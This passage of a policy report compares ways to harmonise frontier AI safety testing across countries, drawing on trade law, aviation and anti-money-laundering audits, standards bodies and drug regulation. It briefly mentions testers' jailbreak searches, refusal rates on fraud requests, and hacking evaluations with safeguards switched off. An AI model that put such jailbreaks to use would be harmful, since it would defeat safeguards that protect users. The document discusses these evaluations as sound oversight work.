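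Most existing AI standards are also voluntary. CAISI's report on DeepSeek imposes no requirements, so it is very unlikely to count as a technical regulation, though a law banning models that failed CAISI's tests might count as one. The agreement also exempts the specifications governments set for their own purchases, and this exemption would probably cover many bans on DeepSeek in government offices.

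It is unclear what would count as an international standard. The agreement defines an international body as one open to all WTO members, and in the tuna case the Appellate Body rejected a standard from a group that countries could join only by invitation. The International Network's guidance on testing might not qualify for the same reason, unless any WTO member could join the network.

A government could still invoke national security. The WTO's main agreement on goods lets members protect their essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges can review whether such an emergency exists, which the United States disputes. Whether that exception also covers breaches of the agreement on technical barriers is unsettled. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019, so a government that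 loses before a panel can often block the ruling by appealing. For now, trade law would help China more in arguing against discrimination than in stopping it.

### Aviation and money laundering

Other fields have tried to make governments apply common standards to their own industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation authorities under a mandatory programme since 1999. Its auditors ask each government the same detailed questions about its laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations, then score how much of an effective oversight system the country has in place. A government with failings must submit a plan to correct them, and ICAO can warn other countries about a serious safety concern.

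The United States already had its own programme, begun in 1992, which rates other countries whose airlines want to serve American airports but does not rate the United States itself. ICAO's programme is more even-handed because it audits American regulators as well.

Early ICAO audits had limited force because the full results were confidential. In 2006 the world's aviation directors agreed that ICAO would publish each country's results with its government's consent, and name the governments that had not consented by March 2008. Publication puts pressure on countries with weak oversight and lets outsiders compare how ICAO treats them. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a serious concern about Thailand, a major tourist destination, and lifted the flag in 2017 after Thailand rechecked its airlines.

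There is little research on whether ICAO's auditors favour particular countries. Even if they don't, a country can do well in an audit and still be too lenient with its most important manufacturer, as the case of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. American regulators certified the aircraft, and other countries largely relied on their work. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft within a day of the second, and the United States did so two days later. Congressional investigators later found that the American regulator had left too much of the safety work to Boeing. European regulators did their own review before they let the aircraft fly again.

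Efforts against money laundering offer clearer evidence of uneven treatment. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international rules. In 2000 and 2001 it blacklisted 23 countries and territories as unco-operative, none of which was a FATF member. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank objected to the coercive approach. In 2002 they agreed to help with assessments under a common method while FATF held off on new rounds of blacklisting.

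Teams of experts from other countries now assess both members and non-members. They grade a country's laws against 40 recommendations and its practical results against 11 goals, and the other governments debate the draft before FATF publishes it. Poor grades on 20 or more recommendations are one trigger for a formal review, after which FATF may put the country on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. FATF has since put members on that list, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

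The lists work partly because banks and investors react to them. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing faster than comparable unlisted ones. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, so an unfair listing can do a lot of damage.

Common rules have not produced equal compliance. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman had researchers pose as customers and email more than 3,700 firms in over 180 countries, asking to set up companies that nobody could trace to their owners. Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the least careful. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. The country stayed off the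 grey list because it had far fewer poor grades than the threshold of 20. FATF applied that threshold consistently, but a gap in the world's largest economy counted as only one of its 40 grades.

In 2024 FATF changed its rules to prioritise reviews of its own members and of countries that are rich or have large financial sectors. The rules normally leave out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. They treat countries differently on purpose, because a weakness in a large financial centre can do more harm abroad than the same weakness in a small economy.

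No body yet checks governments on frontier AI the way ICAO and FATF do in their own fields. Nobody is responsible for checking whether CAISI, UK AISI or China's regulators would have treated the same model differently if it had come from another country.

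## How could national standards be brought into line?

Governments could make their standards more alike without an international body like ICAO, by adopting the same test methods, accepting one another's results, or copying a law that developers already follow. Before choosing an approach, they have to decide how similar they want their standards to be.

### Is it worth doing?

Common standards would most immediately reduce repeated work, such as the three separate hacking tests of the Californian company's model. Common methods would also make scores comparable. Japan AISI's first attempt at testing GLM-5.3 showed that two governments could think they disagree about a model when they have only set up the software differently.

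People who otherwise agree on little want test results to be comparable across countries. Qiao and colleagues, whose report had Chinese and British co-leads, want countries to co-ordinate evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for countries to align their frontier testing, and for governments to make their own tests mandatory before the release of the most advanced models.

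Common rules could also close gaps that developers exploit, for example by using a risky model internally in a country that does not regulate internal use. But this works only if nearly every country with a capable developer joins. If nineteen countries restrict the release of dangerous weights and a twentieth does not, people in all twenty can download weights released in the twentieth. Reducing duplicated tests is much easier, because only the few governments that run the tests need to agree.

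However, the methods may not be ready to standardize. UK AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Giving test agents open internet access was common practice until July 2026. If a treaty had required it, governments would have had to renegotiate the treaty before their testers could safely resume work.

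Institutes that share a testing method also share its flaws. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three institutes use different tests whose errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three use the same faulty test, the chance could stay at 20%. However, using different tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, three independent tests have a 14% chance of producing at least one, which could delay a developer unnecessarily.

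Governments also worry about losing control over how much risk to accept, which is a good reason not to harmonise thresholds. It is a weak reason to refuse to harmonise reports, because a government gives up nothing important by agreeing that every result should state the model version, safeguards, tools, token limit and number of attempts. Common test methods are worth having where testers have tried several and know which work, and thresholds should be harmonised last, if at all.

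Countries would also like their own method to become the common one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which would bring in money and increase its influence over how AI develops.

### The available routes

| Route | How it works | Speed | Who takes part | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standards | National standards bodies agree on a text, which laws can then cite | About three years for a typical standard | Standards bodies from any country | Many general AI standards, few specific to frontier models |
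| European standards | Companies that follow a standard cited by the Commission are presumed to comply with the law | The first AI standards missed a 2025 deadline | Standards bodies from 34 European countries | Work has centred on high-risk uses, not frontier models |
| Guidance from institutes | Testers agree on good practice | 20 months from the Network's launch to its first guidance | Ten members | Covers automated tests; agents are next |
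| Accreditation with mutual recognition | Countries accept results from testers that an approved body has checked | Decades in other fields | Countries whose accreditation bodies pass a review | No established scheme for dangerous-capability tests |
| One large market's rules | Developers follow them everywhere, or other lawmakers copy them | Months to years | Only that market's lawmakers decide | EU and Californian rules in force |
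| International agreement | Governments negotiate commitments or create an agency | Britain wants a first agreement in 2027 | The G20, or a wider group | Proposals only |

#### Formal standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies made up of national delegations with equal votes. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024. It had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more. Both the United States and China take part.

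ISO and IEC usually revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double more than 16 times between revisions. A five-year cycle might suit a definition of "model weights" but not a token limit. Most of the standards are also behind a paywall, which is awkward for testers in small countries.

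The best-known SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can be certified under it without passing any test of whether its models can hack a hospital. The committee may get more frontier expertise from developers such as OpenAI, which takes part in it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also backs Appia, an effort to make safety practices work across organisations and jurisdictions. Although developers know the most about frontier models, they also have the most to gain from a standard that is easy to meet.

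Europe has a more powerful version of this route. The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a *harmonised standard*. Once the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, any company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked for AI standards, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring, to be delivered by April 2025. The first draft did not reach public consultation until October 2025.

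The EU's AI Act lets developers of frontier models rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC could therefore rewrite the most detailed testing rules now in force. Their agreements with ISO and IEC let them adopt an international standard instead of writing a new one.

#### Guidance from testers and companies

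Institutes can move faster than formal standards committees because they write for one another and do not need a vote of national delegations. The Network produced its guidance on automated tests this way. AISI wants good practice to inform formal standards later. The committees would then approve methods that testers have already tried.

Companies may write their own guidance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are considering a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator that approves its rules. An AI version would need a similar supervisor, or its members could lower the standard whenever it became inconvenient.

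#### Copying a large market

A developer that has to write a detailed safety framework for the EU may find it cheaper to use the same one everywhere. Political scientists call this the Brussels effect. Lawmakers can also copy one another, as New York did when it brought its law close to California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world.

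A rule can remain in use even after the law it came from is revoked. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from a 2023 American executive order. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that it was becoming a standard trigger for extra scrutiny. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and South Korea now use the same threshold.

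This route is quick because nobody has to negotiate, but countries outside the large market have no vote on the rules. They can benefit from the documents that companies publish, but less from the regulator's decisions. A Brazilian customer can read the framework that a company wrote for EU regulators, but the European Commission cannot recall a model from Brazil. Developers can also keep models out of a demanding market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

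### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement among governments on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

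None of the Compact's principles commits a government to a particular test or threshold. That makes the Compact easier to sign, but two countries could sign it and still require completely different evidence before a release. Its practical value will depend on the details of proposed standards that UK AISI is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which may help those that accept the principles but have nobody to run the tests.

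The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, so it could bring in governments that the International Network leaves out. Singapore and Kenya are in the Network but not in the G20, although the African Union has a G20 seat. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding.

American opposition is the main obstacle. On 1 September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The next day, under the American presidency, the G20 issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI as a source of productivity and industrial growth. According to Butcher, Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies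 and a very tight timetable among the other difficulties.

An agreement that created no new body would avoid Washington's most explicit objection. Governments could, for example, agree on a common form for incident reports and let existing institutes share the reports. Incident reporting needs improvement, since Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

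Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. If the talks stall, Britain could end 2027 with neither. The Commons committee wants domestic laws as well as a convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure the convention during its presidency. The committee's approach seems safer, because a British law would be useful even without an agreement and would give negotiators a working example to offer other countries.

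### An agency, or a certificate for countries

More ambitious proposals borrow from nuclear energy. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency that would grow out of the institutes' network. It would begin with joint evaluations, develop common safeguards, monitor whether countries apply them, and eventually inspect data centres. Countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips.

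Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme in 2023, in which an international body would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Each government would write and enforce its own rules, and the body would check whether they met a minimum standard. Certified countries could refuse to trade in AI products and components with those that failed. The scheme would leave more room for national law than a single global regulator would, but it would struggle, as FATF does, to discipline a powerful member.

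Chips are a promising means of pressure because few companies can make the best ones. Belfield counts between one and three suppliers for many steps in the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on an international list of nuclear-related goods. The argument assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken it. A chip ban also would not stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded. Belfield expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to build.

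OpenAI has suggested several versions of an international body. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described one that could include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). A forum proposed by Sam Altman would give the technology to countries and companies that take part and follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* was proposing that the United States lead work on linked national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting.

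Access to models is a weaker incentive than access to chips. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a government that dislikes the rules can wait and download a model that is nearly as good. A country that accepted the forum's rules could still lose access overnight, as Fable 5's foreign users did in June, so it would want some assurance against that.

### A 2024 comparison of three groups

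*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) examines which countries should write which standards. It compares three groups by responsiveness (how quickly they can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether enough countries and interests take part for others to trust it) and expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it would suit |
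|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Test methods and safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, possibly with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes, such as incident response plans |
| The members of ISO/IEC's AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared terms and technical interfaces |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The paper recommends using all three groups, with the institutes linking them. For example, an allied group could quickly agree on a test method and then submit it to ISO/IEC for wider approval. This division of labour still makes sense, but several of the conditions the paper assumed have changed.

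The assumption that the Seoul signatories would be like-minded has been harder to believe since the September dispute over British access to American models. The group that formed also includes Kenya, which makes it a little more legitimate.

The allies have been slower than a "high" rating suggests. Their first guidance took 20 months and covers only automated tests, which are the easiest kind to standardise. ISO takes about three years, so the allies' advantage is modest. They have also made no visible progress on safety thresholds, the paper's example of what they would do best. This is unsurprising, because safety thresholds depend partly on national conditions such as hospitals, which can differ greatly even between countries with the same values.

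According to the paper, UK AISI would also need a wider mandate to set standards. In November 2026 Burnham gave the institute the job of publishing proposed international standards, although it still cannot enforce them.

Co-operation between the United States and China has become easier in one way, because China now has a formal safety institute to act as a counterpart, which it lacked in 2024. In other ways it has become harder. The paper expressed hope that preparations for the Paris summit of February 2025 would bring the two governments closer, but China signed the summit's declaration and the United States refused. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the gap as growing, but Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two governments held an AI dialogue that September. The paper suggested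 that the two countries work together on incident response, which still looks like a good place to start because neither side has to accept the other's view of how much risk is tolerable.

### How laboratories and drug regulators do it

Mutual recognition lets countries accept one another's test results while still making their own decisions. The most developed system of this kind covers laboratories. In each country, an accreditation body checks whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. The accreditation bodies review one another, and those that pass can join an arrangement run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Members of the arrangement treat one another's accredited laboratories as equally reliable. ILAC agreed to merge with its sister organisation for certifiers from January 2026.

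A single arrangement saves a great deal of negotiation. Without one, *n* countries would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate agreements to cover every pair, which is 45 for ten countries and 4,950 for a hundred. But accreditation bodies first met under ILAC's name in 1977 and did not sign their arrangement until 2000.

ILAC's members recognise a laboratory's ability to measure something properly, not the safety of what it measures. Two countries can accept the same laboratory's figure for the pesticide on an apple but apply different legal limits, and a regulator can still insist on its own test. If a laboratory's work is poor, its accreditation body can suspend its accreditation for the affected tests. If the accreditation body is at fault, ILAC can suspend that body, and all the laboratories it accredits can lose their international recognition.

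An AI version would need a way to check testers against a known answer. An accreditation body could commission a model that shows a particular hacking skill only when a tester elicits it well, send the model to every applicant, and see who finds the skill. The body would have to repeat the exercise often, since a team that could elicit skills from last year's models may not know how to do so with this year's.

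Medicines are a closer match to frontier AI, because the product is risky, the evidence is expensive and the regulator has to decide. In 1990, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for testing medicines. The ICH also created a common format for applications, so a company can use most of the same file in every member's territory.

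Drug regulators can use the same trials and still decide separately whether to approve a drug. In June 2021 the American regulator approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. That December the European regulator's committee recommended refusing it after reviewing largely the same trials. The two disagreed about what the evidence justified, but the company did not have to run the trials twice.

A 1998 ICH guideline also allows for local differences. A regulator can accept foreign trial results but ask for a *bridging study*, a smaller local study that checks whether those results are likely to hold for its own population. If they are, nobody has to repeat the full trials.

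Drug regulators have relied on shared data that proved untrustworthy. In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences, a testing company in Hyderabad, had manipulated heart recordings in studies of generic drugs. European regulators reviewed about 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that relied on the site's studies. They kept more than 300 on the market because other studies supported them, and recommended suspending about 700. They could sort the medicines this way because their files showed which approvals depended on which studies.

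Regulators can also be slow to trust one another. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but did not start doing so until 2017.

### A model tested in London and released in Brazil

Suppose UK AISI tests a closed model in March and the developer launches it in Brazil in April. Brazil's institute, which is outside the International Network, gets the full British report but had no access to the model before release. A bank in São Paulo wants to use the model as a Portuguese-language customer service agent connected to Pix, Brazil's instant payment system.

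| British result | Does it transfer? | What Brazil still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards off, the model takes over a simulated hospital network in four of ten attempts | Yes, as evidence of what the model can do | Find out how many Brazilian hospitals have the same weaknesses |
| The model turns a known browser flaw into a working attack | Yes, because Brazilians use the same browser | Check how quickly organisations install the fix |
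| Volunteers do better at a laboratory task with the model | Partly | Consider whether local users have similar skills and equipment |
| Testers find a universal jailbreak in English | Yes, as a warning, if the Brazilian version has the same safeguards | Assume that it works until the developer shows otherwise |
| Testers find no universal jailbreak in 60 hours of work in English | Only for English | Search again in Portuguese |
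| The model refuses 97% of fraud requests in English | Not without a local check | Test it in Portuguese, including on Pix scams |
| The British bank that tried the agent found no data leaks | No, because the tools and customer data differ | Test the whole system that the São Paulo bank will use |
| The British government raised no objection | No | Make its own decision |

The table applies only if the developer is selling the version that UK AISI tested. If the developer has added a payment tool since March, the hacking results may still be useful, but UK AISI's tests of how the agent behaves no longer cover the product.

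Brazil could use a bridging test to decide whether to accept the British fraud result. Its institute writes 100 malicious requests in Portuguese, half translated from the British set and half based on local Pix scams. It decides in advance to accept the British finding if the 95% interval for the Portuguese refusal rate lies entirely above 85%. If the model refuses 95 requests, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 98%, and Brazil can accept the finding without further testing. If it refuses 80, the interval runs from 71% to 87%, and Brazil needs a full local test. In either case, the institute should also report the translated and local requests separately, because a model that refuses all 50 translations but 45 of the 50 local requests has a specific weakness that can't be seen in the combined rate.

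Suppose Brazil accepts the hacking risk to its hospitals, but in June UK AISI discovers a fault in its simulated network, and the model's true success rate turns out to be closer to eight in ten. UK AISI would need to tell every government that used the result, so it must have kept a list of them. Brazil would have to reopen its decision about hospitals, and perhaps ask the developer to restrict the model's hacking abilities in the meantime. The Portuguese fraud test would still be valid, because Brazil ran it separately.
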